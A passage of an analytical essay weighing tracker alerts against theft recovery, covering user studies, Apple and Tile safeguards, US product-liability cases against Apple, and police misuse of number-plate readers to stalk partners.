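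The two sides of the inequality add up to about £10 million. The earlier middle estimates for all theft and all stalking added up to more than £30 billion, nearly all of which is irrelevant to the decision.

### Do trackers recover stolen property?

The number of lost recoveries is hard to estimate because the evidence that trackers recover stolen goods is mostly anecdotal. *6 Times When AirTags Turned The Tide On Thieves* (Sarwar, 2024) collects six successes. Such stories show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens, because failed attempts rarely make the news.

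The rate is probably modest. *Can't Keep Them Away* (Turk, Hutchings and Beresford) cites research showing that thieves usually get rid of stolen items quickly, often within the hour. By then, the owner may not have noticed the theft, let alone persuaded a police officer to come.

The best figures on the benefits of trackers concern luggage. Apple (2026) quotes the airline technology company SITA, which says that carriers using shared tag locations report 26% fewer baggage delays and 90% fewer bags lost for good. Apple doesn't explain how the airlines made the comparison. The figures also don't apply to theft, because an airline, unlike a thief, wants to return the bag. A police force could measure the benefit for theft by asking every victim whether the stolen item had a tag and whether they got it back.

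### How the delay has changed

An AirTag's sound and the alert on the victim's phone run on separate timers. At launch in 2021, the tag stayed silent until it had been away from its owner for three days. Apple later changed this to a random time between 8 and 24 hours, according to Six Colors' *Apple revamps AirTag privacy measures, will build Android app*.

iPhones showed the phone alert from the start, and Turk and colleagues report that Apple cut its delay from 8–24 hours to 4–8 hours. Their starting figure may be a mix-up, since Fleishman, in *AirTag 2 doesn’t break crowdsourcing or anti-stalking measures*, gives 8 to 24 hours for the sound only. Either way, people who contrast three days at launch with the four to eight hours cited in lawsuits are comparing a noise with a phone alert. Both warnings did become faster, but by less than that comparison suggests.

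Kaiann Drance, an Apple marketing executive, explained the three days by telling The Washington Post that the company "wanted to balance how these alerts are going off in the environment" with the risk of unwanted tracking (MacRumors' *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report*). In other words, Apple's stated concern was tags chirping when nobody was in danger, not theft. Apple sells the AirTag for finding lost belongings and, as Turk and colleagues note, tells customers not to use it to locate stolen goods.

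### What a shorter delay is worth

The same inequality works for a change in the delay, if the assessor counts only what happens in the hours that the change removes. Suppose a company is considering cutting the delay from eight hours to four, and a tenth of the 27,000 yearly recoveries in the example happen between the fourth hour and the eighth. Owners would lose at most 2,700 recoveries, worth £1.35 million, if every one of those thieves received the earlier alert and threw the tag away. Recoveries in the first four hours or after the eighth would be at no greater risk than before.

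Divided among the 6,000 victims whom the alert helps, £1.35 million is £225 each, or about 2% of the harm from an average case. Ignoring false alarms, the shorter delay is worthwhile if four fewer hours of tracking would prevent an average of at least £225 of harm per victim.

How much a safeguard would prevent depends on what the stalker is trying to learn. In *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!*, Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues (2023) tested AirTags and Samsung's SmartTags and concluded that tracking someone's precise location in real time was impractical. But with a delay of only an hour, a stalker could retrace half of the victim's movements to within ten metres.

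An alert after four hours could prevent nearly all of the monitoring when a woman's former husband already knows her address and wants to monitor her for weeks. It may come too late for someone who has moved to escape him, because one journey home reveals the new address. A draft technical standard describes a composite case of this kind, based on reports from the field, in which a parent who has fled an abusive partner moves to a flat two towns away. The parent takes care not to be followed after a visit with the children, but the former partner arrives at the flat two days later.

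Apple's alert normally appears when the person gets home or reaches another important place, or otherwise by the end of the day. This timing reduces false alarms, but it means a stalker may learn the victim's address before the victim knows about the tag.

### How well the alerts work

In *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) gave AirTags to 50 colleagues, who kept them for two days or until an alert arrived. Everyone knew about the tag, and the researchers checked that each phone had the right settings.

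| | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People who received an alert | 25 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Median delay, where an alert came | 4 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Average delay, where an alert came | 4 hours 58 minutes | 11 hours 51 minutes |

The iPhone delays ranged from one to 24 hours, so "four to eight hours" fairly describes a typical case but doesn't guarantee a warning within that time. A perfect score from only 25 people doesn't rule out failures, and iPhones could be missing as many as 11% of tags. A stalking victim who sued Apple in September 2026 says she never received a warning (AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026)).

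The Android result may be out of date, because the newest iPhone software in the test, iOS 17.2.1, came out before Apple and Google announced shared support for these alerts in May 2024. But the test conditions were favourable, and many participants would have missed the alert with their usual settings because they had turned off Bluetooth or location services for unrelated reasons. People with very old phones, or no phone, get no alert.

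An alert also has to make sense to the person who receives it. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) describes a second study in which 19 people carried a disguised AirTag, thinking they were testing activity tracking. The alert they received said that an AirTag was moving with them and that its owner could see its location, but didn't mention stalking. The paper reports that many participants disregarded it entirely. One said they would switch off their phone, which doesn't stop a tag from reporting its location. Participants who understood the technology tended to make the tag play a sound, look for it, and consider disabling it.

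The researchers then asked participants to find an AirTag in the boot of a car. Many struggled to hear it, and some couldn't tell whether the sound came from the tag or the phone. Turk and colleagues measured the original AirTag at 86 decibels in the open but only 37 at five metres when it was in a bag, barely above the background level of 34.

These results affect V more than the delay does. In the worked example, 20,000 people are tracked but only 6,000 benefit. If a clearer message persuaded 70% of recipients to act, instead of 50%, another 2,400 people would benefit and about £2.7 million more harm would be prevented. A clearer message would also help some thieves, but a thief who finds an unfamiliar tag on a stolen bicycle probably understands the message already.

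### False alarms when true cases are few

Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) lists innocent causes of alerts, such as a relative's AirPods left in a car. Such situations are far more common than stalking, so even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that phones in England and Wales show one million false alerts a year, about one for every 49 people aged 16 or older. In the worked example, 12,000 tracked people also receive a genuine alert. Only one alert in 84 is genuine, so most recipients will find nothing sinister. The alerts still have some use, because anyone who receives one is about 30 times as likely as the average person to have a stalker's tag nearby.

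False alarms also have a cost, which belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality:

V × h > (R × r) + (F × f)

F is the number of false alarms and f is the cost of each. If checking takes five minutes and an hour is worth £21, each false alarm costs £1.75, and a million cost £1.75 million. This raises the total cost of the alert to about £5.1 million. The alert still passes, but it now has to prevent about 7.7% of the harm to each victim it helps, instead of 5%.

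The larger danger is that people stop paying attention to warnings. Over the two weeks that Heinrich and colleagues studied, their AirGuard app sent 19,584 warnings to 1,986 users, who opened only 799 of them and reported where they had found 12 trackers. Some of the ignored warnings could have been genuine. Tile tags caused nearly three-quarters of the warnings, partly because the app couldn't tell whether a Tile's owner was nearby.

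False alarms can also frighten people. In the same researchers' survey, about 20% of respondents said a false alarm would make them feel anxious or unsafe, rising to 28% among people who had experienced stalking. But 65% said it wouldn't affect them, and 14% would rather have more false alarms than miss a real tracker. Most respondents used AirGuard, so they had already chosen to receive warnings, and the general public may be less tolerant of false alarms.

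Researchers disagree about how much faster the alerts should be. AirGuard can detect a tag in about half an hour, and Turk and colleagues want manufacturers to aim for that. They argue that Apple's waiting period only slightly reduces false alarms. A researcher quoted in Northeastern University's *Apple AirTags can track lost suitcase, but slow to alert for stalking* thinks more alerts could mean a notification on every bus journey. *AirGuard* (2022), the first paper on the app, also acknowledges that early warnings can cause false positives.

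Apple and Google could settle this by publishing how many alerts their phones would send at each delay, and how many people dismiss them. Until they do, I suspect that false alarms are a stronger argument against very fast alerts than theft is. In the example, if halving the delay doubled the number of false alarms, the extra alarms would cost £1.75 million in wasted time, compared with £1.35 million in lost recoveries. If they also reduced the share of victims who act from 50% to 40%, the benefit would fall by another £1.3 million.

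### The shared standard

Tags from one company don't always trigger alerts on another company's phones. *AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing defences as uneven and often ineffective across different companies' systems. A victim can't know which brand a stalker will buy, so gaps in coverage reduce V directly.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT), whose work builds on an earlier proposal from Apple and Google. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), the group's account of the dangers, was still a working draft in August 2026 and expires in February 2027 unless the group replaces it. Companies can already build alerts that work on each other's phones, but they don't yet have a finished standard to follow.

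The draft would require that people can discover unwanted tracking "within a reasonable amount of time", whatever the brand of tag or phone. It doesn't give a number of hours, so companies would still have to decide how long is reasonable, which is the hardest part of the decision. To protect innocent owners, the draft would let someone who finds a tag see only part of the owner's phone number or email address, not a full name or full contact details. The part shown may be enough to recognise a former partner.

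Delano and colleagues rank threats with a risk matrix that, unlike the military grid, gives different risk levels to threats with the same impact and likelihood. Seven threats have a high impact and a medium likelihood, but four are rated high risk and three medium. Stalkers' use of GPS trackers is rated high, while gaps between different companies' networks are rated medium, even though the draft lists no effective remedy for those gaps. Delano and colleagues may have had good reasons for separating these threats, but readers can't tell what they were from the impact and likelihood ratings.

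### A louder tag, and limits on what it reports

Apple's second-generation AirTag, released in January 2026, kept the existing protections and made the speaker 50% louder. Apple says people can hear it from up to twice as far away, which in the open corresponds to an increase of about six decibels. That would raise the 37 decibels that Turk and colleagues measured to about 43, which is much easier to notice above a background of 34.

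The new tag also has a longer Bluetooth range, so passing phones are more likely to detect it and report its position. Fleishman expects this to make tracking more likely to succeed, which would help stalkers as well as owners. An assessor should therefore count the longer range separately from the louder speaker.

Google limits what its network reports. According to Fleishman, Android phones pass on a tag's location only in busy places, and they don't report tags near a home address that someone has registered with Google. Google also restricts how often an owner can get updates. These limits protect people who never see an alert, and they can keep a new address secret, whereas an alert on arriving home comes too late to do that. They also make it harder for an owner to find a stolen bicycle in a thief's garage, but have very little effect on finding a suitcase in an airport.

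### Tile's bargain with its customers

Tile, an older tracker company, tried to separate honest owners from stalkers by checking their identities. Heinrich and colleagues describe its anti-theft mode, in which an owner supplied a copy of an identity card and agreed to pay $1 million if they used a tag to track somebody without consent. In return, Tile hid the owner's tags from the scan people could use to look for unknown trackers.

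Hiding tags from Tile's scan probably had less effect than it seems to. The scan worked only for people who had installed Tile's app and started the scan themselves. It lasted about ten minutes and stopped if they left the screen (*Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025)). Few thieves would have bothered to use it, and few victims would have known to. Hiding the tags therefore gave owners a small benefit and took a small protection from victims, though the victims who did use the scan were probably those with the most reason to be afraid.

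The penalty is also weaker than it looks. A stalker risks paying only if someone finds the tag, and the mode made that less likely. If the chance of being caught and made to pay the $1 million were one in 1,000, the expected penalty would be $1,000. Few people could pay the full amount even if they were caught. The identity check may deter a stranger who hopes to remain anonymous, but it is less likely to deter a former partner, whose name the victim already knows.

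Heinrich and colleagues see Tile's scheme as a way to combine protection against theft and stalking. I think this overstates its protection against stalking, because an identity check, like Apple's registered accounts, helps only after the victim has found the tag. A company could adopt Tile's identity check and keep its own alerts.

### The accessory that lasted two weeks

On 30 September 2026, the accessory maker ElevationLab announced a $9.99 device that permanently disables an AirTag's speaker. On 13 October, after heavy criticism, it said it was withdrawing the product (Mendes, *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*, 2026). The company apologised and acknowledged that the device could help people track victims without their knowledge, according to AppleInsider's *Elevation Lab pulls its AirTag Silencer over stalking concerns, issues apology* (2026).

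ElevationLab had a genuine reason for making the product, since thieves had stolen its staff's bicycles. *Silencing AirTags enables stalkers and domestic violence* (Six Colors, 2026) reports a response from the company's chief executive, Casey Hopkins, who said that victims would still receive phone alerts and that determined people could already silence a tag. He added that about 200 million AirTags were in use and that the overwhelming majority of people just wanted to track their own things. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw the product as part of a mindset that "things are more important than people".

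The relevant facts are who would buy the accessory and what it would change, not Hopkins's total of 200 million. Suppose the company sold 50,000, thieves steal 5% of the honest buyers' tagged items each year, and a silent tag raises the chance of recovery by five percentage points. Suppose also that the sound would have helped one in ten victims of dishonest buyers.

- Each honest buyer gains 0.05 × 0.05 × £500 = £1.25 a year.
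- Each dishonest buyer causes 0.1 × £1,110 = £111 of harm.

On these invented figures, the accessory does more harm than good if more than about 1.1% of its buyers are stalkers.

The real share is unknown, but figures from Australia suggest that it could easily have been above 1%. A crime commission in New South Wales obtained shops' records of people who bought tracking devices in 2023. About 750 of 3,000 buyers, or one in four, had a history of domestic violence, and another 126 were subject to apprehended violence orders when they bought the devices. A history of violence doesn't prove that someone bought a tracker for stalking, and the figures cover trackers in general, but they do undermine the assumption that misuse is limited to a few extreme cases.

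Hopkins is partly right about phone alerts, because they make the sound less important. But 11 of the 25 Android users in the 2024 test received no alert, and the sound may be the only warning for people like them.

### When people change their behaviour

If trackers become useless for stalking, some stalkers will use something else. Heinrich and colleagues found that stalkers used an average of 6.6 methods, and they point out that a stalker with access to the victim's phone can follow its location through an app. Partly because stalkers may switch methods, the worked example credits an alert with preventing only a tenth of the harm.

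Stalkers can't always switch easily from tags to another tool. Satellite trackers with a mobile connection existed long before the AirTag, but Fleishman writes that their price, size and battery life kept most people from using them. Phone apps generally require access to the phone, which a stranger rarely has. A safeguard on cheap tags can therefore stop some stalkers, even if a determined one finds another way. The worst case is a stalker who switches to a GPS tracker, because it can be more precise and report in real time. Delano and colleagues encourage the makers of GPS trackers to add Bluetooth so that phones can detect them too.

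Owners can also switch to other forms of protection. Someone with a £4,000 bicycle can buy a dedicated GPS tracker, a better lock or insurance. An AirTag's alerts then cost them the extra price of the alternative, which may be much less than the value of the bicycle.

Some of the recoveries that alerts prevent would also have gone badly. Cult of Mac reports that police have repeatedly urged owners not to confront thieves, but some owners still do. The Home Office puts the cost of an offence of violence with injury at £15,880. If one recovery in 100 left the owner injured, the expected cost would be about £159 per recovery, which would reduce the net value of a £500 recovery by almost a third. If about one in 31 did, the average £500 recovery would be worth nothing. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate, and it should be close to zero when the police collect the property.

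### Helping owners without weakening alerts

Heinrich and colleagues asked respondents whether finding lost items mattered more to them than the potential misuse of trackers, and the answers split almost evenly. Changes that help owners without weakening the alerts don't require choosing between the two.

Apple's location sharing for lost luggage is the best example so far of a feature that makes a tag more useful without making it harder to detect. An owner can send a link to the item's location to any of more than 50 airlines, and only authorised staff can open it. The link stops working when the owner gets the item back, or after seven days.

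A similar arrangement with the police could help with theft. The owner would report the theft and share the tag's location, and an officer would decide whether to visit. Owners would then have less reason to go themselves. An officer at the address can also distinguish a stolen bicycle from a former wife's car, which a phone can't do. If a stalker made a false report, the officer would find a victim instead of a thief, and should not tell the stalker where she was.

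Police time is the difficulty, since a visit to an address could easily cost more than the £150 that forces spend on an average bicycle theft. If a visit cost £200 and one in three recovered a £500 bicycle, the police would spend £600 per bicycle recovered. Visits would make more sense for vans full of tools, or for an address where several tags had gone missing. Police could also catch a thief who would have stolen again, a benefit not counted in the value of a single bicycle.

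## How courts weigh the same harms

A stalking victim who sues a tracker's manufacturer asks a court to weigh her harm against the tracker's benefits. She sues under tort law, which lets people seek compensation for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. This resembles comparing expected harms, but courts consider one design and one victim at a time.

### The Hand formula

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned the Anna C, a barge carrying flour that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Workers from a tug had adjusted the barge's mooring lines carelessly, and six barges drifted away together. A tanker's propeller then made a hole in the Anna C. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

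Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if:

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm. Suppose an attendant costs $10 a day, an unattended barge has a one-in-2,000 chance each day of breaking loose and sinking, and a sinking costs $30,000. The expected harm is $15 a day, so the owner should pay for the attendant. At a quieter pier, where the chance is one in 5,000, the expected harm is $6 a day and the owner needn't pay.

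This example assumes that an attendant would always save the barge. If he would save it only half the time, he would prevent $7.50 of harm a day at the busy pier and wouldn't be worth $10. The right-hand side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Hand made the same distinction when he divided the losses. An attendant couldn't have stopped the barges from drifting, so the owner could recover all the collision damage. But an attendant could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

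Hand put no numbers into the formula. He ruled only that an attendant had to be present during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

In the earlier worked example, the unwanted-tracking alert passes Hand's test because it prevents £6.7 million of harm and costs £5.1 million. But very little of that cost falls on Apple, so almost any alert would look worthwhile to a court that counted only the manufacturer's costs.

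### California's risk-benefit test

California also lets victims sue over a product's design without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Tobriner (1978), writing for the state's supreme court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, set out the rules. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him.

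Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits don't outweigh its risks. A jury can consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users. The last factor mattered in Barker's case, where his side said the loader needed seat belts and the defence said belts would make it harder to escape in an emergency.

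The standard jury instruction, quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, requires the victim to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The manufacturer then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Tobriner reasoned that the manufacturer should carry this burden because it knows far more about the feasibility and cost of other designs.

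| | Negligence | Risk-benefit test |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury judges | The manufacturer's conduct | The design itself |
| Who must prove the harm and its cause | The victim | The victim |
| Who must prove whether the design was good enough | The victim | The manufacturer |
| Effect of showing that the manufacturer took reasonable care | Defeats the claim | Doesn't defeat the claim |

The effects of a faster alert are so uncertain that the burden of proof could easily decide a case about trackers. Unlike a risk matrix, a court has a rule for evenly balanced evidence. If a jury found such a tie, the victim would lose a negligence claim but win under the risk-benefit test, provided she had shown that the design contributed to her harm.

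### What two of the plaintiffs alleged

The main case about trackers is *Hughes v. Apple, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirty-eight people said that stalkers had used AirTags to follow them and that Apple's safeguards were inadequate. In March 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on Apple's request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge must assume that what the plaintiffs say is true.

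John Kirkman had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife, whose behaviour frightened him. On Father's Day weekend in 2022, she came to the house, banged on the door and stayed for several hours. The next day, his iPad showed an alert about an unknown AirTag, which he found after several days of searching, taped inside his car's rear bumper. His daughter had received a similar alert earlier but hadn't understood it. If her alert came before the visit, clearer wording might have helped the family more than a faster alert.

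Àine O'Neill had moved from Ireland to Los Angeles to work in film and television. In November 2022, a phone alert showed that an AirTag's owner could see where she lived and worked. She could hear the tag under her car but couldn't find it. Apple said it couldn't disable the tag unless she had it in her hands, and the police said they couldn't fully help without it either. A garage offered to strip the car, but she couldn't afford it. The alerts continued for more than a month, and she never learned who had tracked her. She moved back to Ireland, giving up a recurring television role and the savings she had meant to spend on a home.

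### Why three plaintiffs could continue

In California, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, unless a court makes an exception for a whole category of conduct. Chhabria therefore asked whether companies that make trackers should be exempt from taking care to prevent stalking.

The most important factor was foreseeability, meaning whether this kind of conduct predictably leads to this kind of harm. Chhabria thought common sense was enough to show that selling a small, cheap tracker would lead to some stalking. The plaintiffs also said that campaigners and technologists had warned Apple. Apple argued that the court should ask whether stalking was foreseeable despite the company's safeguards. Chhabria replied that the quality of the safeguards was relevant to the later question of whether Apple had taken enough care.

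A harm can be foreseeable and still be very rare, and the order gives no estimate of how many AirTags stalkers use. Foreseeability also wasn't enough to decide the issue, because of an earlier California appeals court ruling. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver distracted by FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had caused a crash, and the court found the harm foreseeable but still ruled for Apple. Chhabria gave several reasons for treating trackers differently.

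| | Distracted driving | Stalking with an AirTag |
|---|---|---|
| Link between function and harm | A phone has many functions, and crashes are incidental to them | Tracking is the tag's only function, and it causes the harm |
| Steps before the harm | The driver uses the app, misses a hazard and crashes | The stalker uses the tag to follow the victim |
| Effect on other products | Makers of maps, radios and even coffee might face similar claims | No similar effect |
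| State policy | California allows some phone use in cars | Stalking is illegal |
| Value of the product | Central to everyday life | Useful, but much less important |

The last comparison is weaker than the others because it uses the total value of each product. A safeguard, such as an alert on a tag or a lock that stops drivers from making video calls, would remove only part of that value.

Apple also argued that strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, covers only physical harm. Chhabria rejected this argument, which would have excluded most of the harm in the earlier estimates for stalking, where fear and disruption cost far more than violence and death combined.

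The plaintiffs then had to connect their injuries to a particular fault in the safeguards. Kirkman, O'Neill and Hollye Humphreys had done so. Humphreys said she ignored alerts for three days because she didn't know what they meant. Roger Hembd said his wife had hidden AirTags in their son's belongings, but an alert revealed the first and beeping led him to another inside a Batman doll. The safeguards seemed to have worked, so his distress didn't show that they were defective. A fifth Californian, Pamela Luan, suffered a year of threats and harassment, but the complaint didn't make clear what part the AirTags had played.

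Chhabria let the negligence and risk-benefit claims of Kirkman, O'Neill and Humphreys continue, though he called it "a close question". He dismissed the other plaintiffs' claims but allowed them to try again. He ruled only that the three had described claims that could succeed if they proved them, not that Apple was at fault. He wrote that Apple might eventually show that the law didn't require it to do more.

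### From one case to dozens

The plaintiffs wanted a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Differences between state laws already made this difficult. In November 2024, Chhabria dismissed product liability claims from outside California for the time being, according to Law360's *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*. The victims' phones also differed. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Courthouse News said roughly half the class members used Android, which has had different alerts from the iPhone.

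In March 2026, Chhabria refused to certify three nationwide classes, according to Mealey's' *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (2026). MacRumors reports that the reasons were differences in state law and the individual nature of each stalking incident. Top Class Actions (2026) adds that the named plaintiffs couldn't show that stalkers would use AirTags against them again, so they weren't entitled to seek an order changing Apple's conduct towards the whole class. *Apple AirTag Judge Compares Fight To Uber Sex Assault MDL* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria had earlier compared the case to the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, which went ahead as coordinated individual suits. The refusal to certify didn't decide whether the AirTag was defective.

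More than 30 individual suits followed. According to MacRumors, they cite internal Apple documents from the original case, which say the safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". This wording is weak evidence of a defect, because no alert could prevent all stalking. The documents also acknowledge that Apple should have consulted domestic abuse organisations about its policy on unwanted tracking before selling the tag. That acknowledgement is more relevant to negligence, which concerns Apple's conduct, than to the risk-benefit test.

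Other victims filed new suits from August to October 2026:

- **Michigan:** two women from the Detroit area sued on 10 August, saying that former partners had tracked them. They allege negligence, defective design, invasion of privacy and breaches of state consumer law (Apple World Today's *Two Detroit women are suing Apple over alleged AirTags stalking* (2026)).
- **Oregon:** a woman says that her former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car and that her iPhone never warned her. According to her suit, police have charged him with stalking (Sellers (2026), in *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*).
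- **Louisiana:** a woman says that an unknown person secretly tracked her, according to her lawyers' announcement, Bradley/Grombacher's *Lawsuit Filed Against Apple Alleging AirTag Design Enabled Covert Tracking* (2026).
- **October:** another suit concerns how easily people can disable tracking alerts and demands stronger safeguards (AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026)).

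Causation in the Oregon case could depend on the woman's phone settings. In the 2024 test with researchers' colleagues, all 25 iPhones with the right settings gave a warning. Apple could therefore argue that her settings were responsible, while she could argue that a safe design wouldn't depend on them.

As of early December 2026, none of the individual suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether Apple is liable. In Sellers's summary, Apple generally argues that the suits unfairly blame it for other people's crimes. MacRumors readers made a similar point by asking whether a shop should be liable when a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife.

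Chhabria's point that a tag has only one function doesn't fully distinguish it from a knife, which also has one main function and injures people by performing it. A better distinction is that a tracker can warn the person it is following, whereas nobody knows how to make a kitchen knife that cuts vegetables but not people. This difference matters under the risk-benefit test because courts consider whether a safer design is feasible. A matrix would show the danger of stabbing or stalking, but not what a manufacturer could change.

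### Who is missing from the courtroom

A trial can examine one victim's losses in detail. The average of £8,400 for fear and disruption doesn't reflect O'Neill's lost career and emergency move, but a jury could value those losses from evidence about her life. However, an emotional story may also encourage probability neglect. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors are supposed to judge the design by its effects on everyone who uses it or is harmed by it.

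Theft victims aren't parties to these suits. Apple can partly speak for them, because the jury may consider what users would lose under a safer design. But Apple tells customers not to use AirTags to find stolen goods, so it would be awkward for the company to cite theft recovery as a benefit. If a jury ignored that benefit, the cost of the alert in the worked example would fall from £5.1 million to £1.75 million. The same problem would arise with O'Neill's complaint that Apple couldn't disable a tag remotely. A thief who received an alert could use remote disabling too, and only Apple would be in court to point this out.

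The victims who sue are also a small and unusual group. There is roughly one individual suit for every 1,000 stalking reports that Apple received by April 2024. People who never find the tag don't know they could sue, and those an alert protected have little to sue about. Courts therefore hear mostly about safeguards that failed but left enough evidence to prove it. Estimating how often alerts fail from lawsuits would give a figure that is far too high.

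Courts also find it easier to compensate for past harm than to prevent future harm. In the worked example, stalkers use trackers against about one in every 2,450 people aged 16 or older each year. The number of victims next year might be fairly predictable, but hardly anyone could prove that they would be one of them. A regulator could require a safeguard based on that number, without waiting for a particular victim to come forward.

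## Weighing police and shop surveillance against theft

Police forces and shops also track people to deal with theft. This creates a conflict similar to the one over trackers, but potential victims are less able to protect themselves. They may find a hidden tag, but they have no device to find if a police officer follows them through roadside cameras.

### Do number-plate readers reduce car theft?

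A number-plate reader is a camera that photographs passing cars, reads their plates and stores the time and place. Police can ask for an alert when a stolen car goes past, or look up where a car has been. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that Flock, the most prominent American supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras recording 20 billion scans a month. Officers don't need a warrant to search the scans.

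The strongest studies tested an older technology, licence-plate readers mounted on patrol cars. City Journal describes two randomised trials. One found no detectable effect on car theft. In the other, the patrols led to more arrests and recovered cars but no fall in theft. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to such research, rates these patrols "Ineffective". Fixed cameras could work better because they monitor a road all day.

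Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied nearly 100 fixed readers in one city. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most readers. But the improvement could not be distinguished from chance after the analysis accounted for differences between cases, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

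The best estimate for fixed cameras comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. They compared 216 police agencies that installed cameras with agencies that had none. City Journal puts the number of comparison agencies at about 1,800, and Reason Foundation puts it at 3,108. Car theft fell by about 11% in the year after the cameras went live, and other property crime did not fall to the same extent. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but the typical recovery came about six hours sooner. Flock Safety supplied the installation data but says it did not fund the study.

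The share of car thefts that police solved also rose, by about 16%, but the rise began before the recorded start dates. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. That push could also account for some of the 11%. The smaller change in other property crime doesn't rule this out, because a campaign against car thieves would have little effect on shoplifters. The 16% increase is also small in absolute terms. American police solved only 8.2% of car thefts in 2023, and a 16% improvement would raise that to about 9.5%.

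### Officers who followed their partners

In Kechi, Kansas, a police lieutenant used Flock to follow his estranged wife. The Washington Post reports that he texted her demanding to know where she had taken their children and later described the day-care centre whose location she had hidden from him. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months' probation.

The police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times between June and October 2023, and for her new boyfriend's 64 times, according to TechSpot. He also followed the couple in his police vehicle. He resigned and admitted he had acted out of jealousy. In another Kansas case, prosecutors in 2026 charged a former Bonner Springs officer with using plate readers to stalk his estranged wife and two men. He had not entered a plea by August.

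In Georgia, the police chief of Braselton looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her daughter about 600 times. Bakely took her car to a mechanic three times to have it searched for trackers. An unwanted-tracking alert could not have helped her, because there was no tag. The chief died before his trial.

By August 2026, The Washington Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, the targets were partners, former partners, their new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. By April 2026, the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, had found at least 14 recent cases of romantic stalking, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. The institute's running list, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic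 Interests* (2026), later reached about 90. Roughly half of its entries are dated before April, so much of the growth came from finding older cases.

### What the search logs miss

An investor in Flock told The Washington Post that the number of misuse cases was "infinitesimally small". Flock has 140,000 active users, and its system featured in 46 of the newspaper's 50 cases, or about one case for every 3,000 users. By the 1993 military numbers, misuse at that rate is "remote", but the rate includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

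Each search leaves a record of the officer, the plate, the time and a stated reason. These logs can expose someone who looks up the same car hundreds of times, often in the middle of the night. But the Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases on its list, and most emerged after a victim complained. Some victims discovered the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released by local governments, but victims can't do this if their police force keeps its logs private.

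The reasons officers enter for plate-reader searches are often useless. In Norfolk, Virginia, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An officer in Milwaukee allegedly entered "investigation" for each of nearly 180 searches for a woman he was dating and her former partner. Auditors may also misuse the system themselves. A Milwaukee detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of plate readers has been charged with misusing them too.

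The number of detected cases is the true number multiplied by the chance of detection. If one offender in ten is detected, the 46 cases mean there would be 460 offenders. If one in 100 is detected, there would be 4,600, or about one user in 30. The detected cases are also likely to be unusual, because an officer who searches for an ex-wife twice is much harder to spot than one who does it 600 times.

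Confirmed cases of misuse could be far fewer than actual ones. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) reports that official investigations found that 88 police staff had misused driver's licence data in a year, fewer than 1% of the 11,000 users. But more than half of all users had made questionable-looking searches, such as looking up people with their own surname or mostly people of one sex. Many of those searches may have been innocent, so half is far too high an estimate of the share of users who misused the data, but 88 is almost certainly too low a count.

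Random audits would narrow the range. Auditors could choose 1,000 Flock users and compare their searches with case files. Even if they found no misuse, the rule of three would allow for up to 420 offenders among the 140,000 users.

### Comparing prevented thefts with misuse

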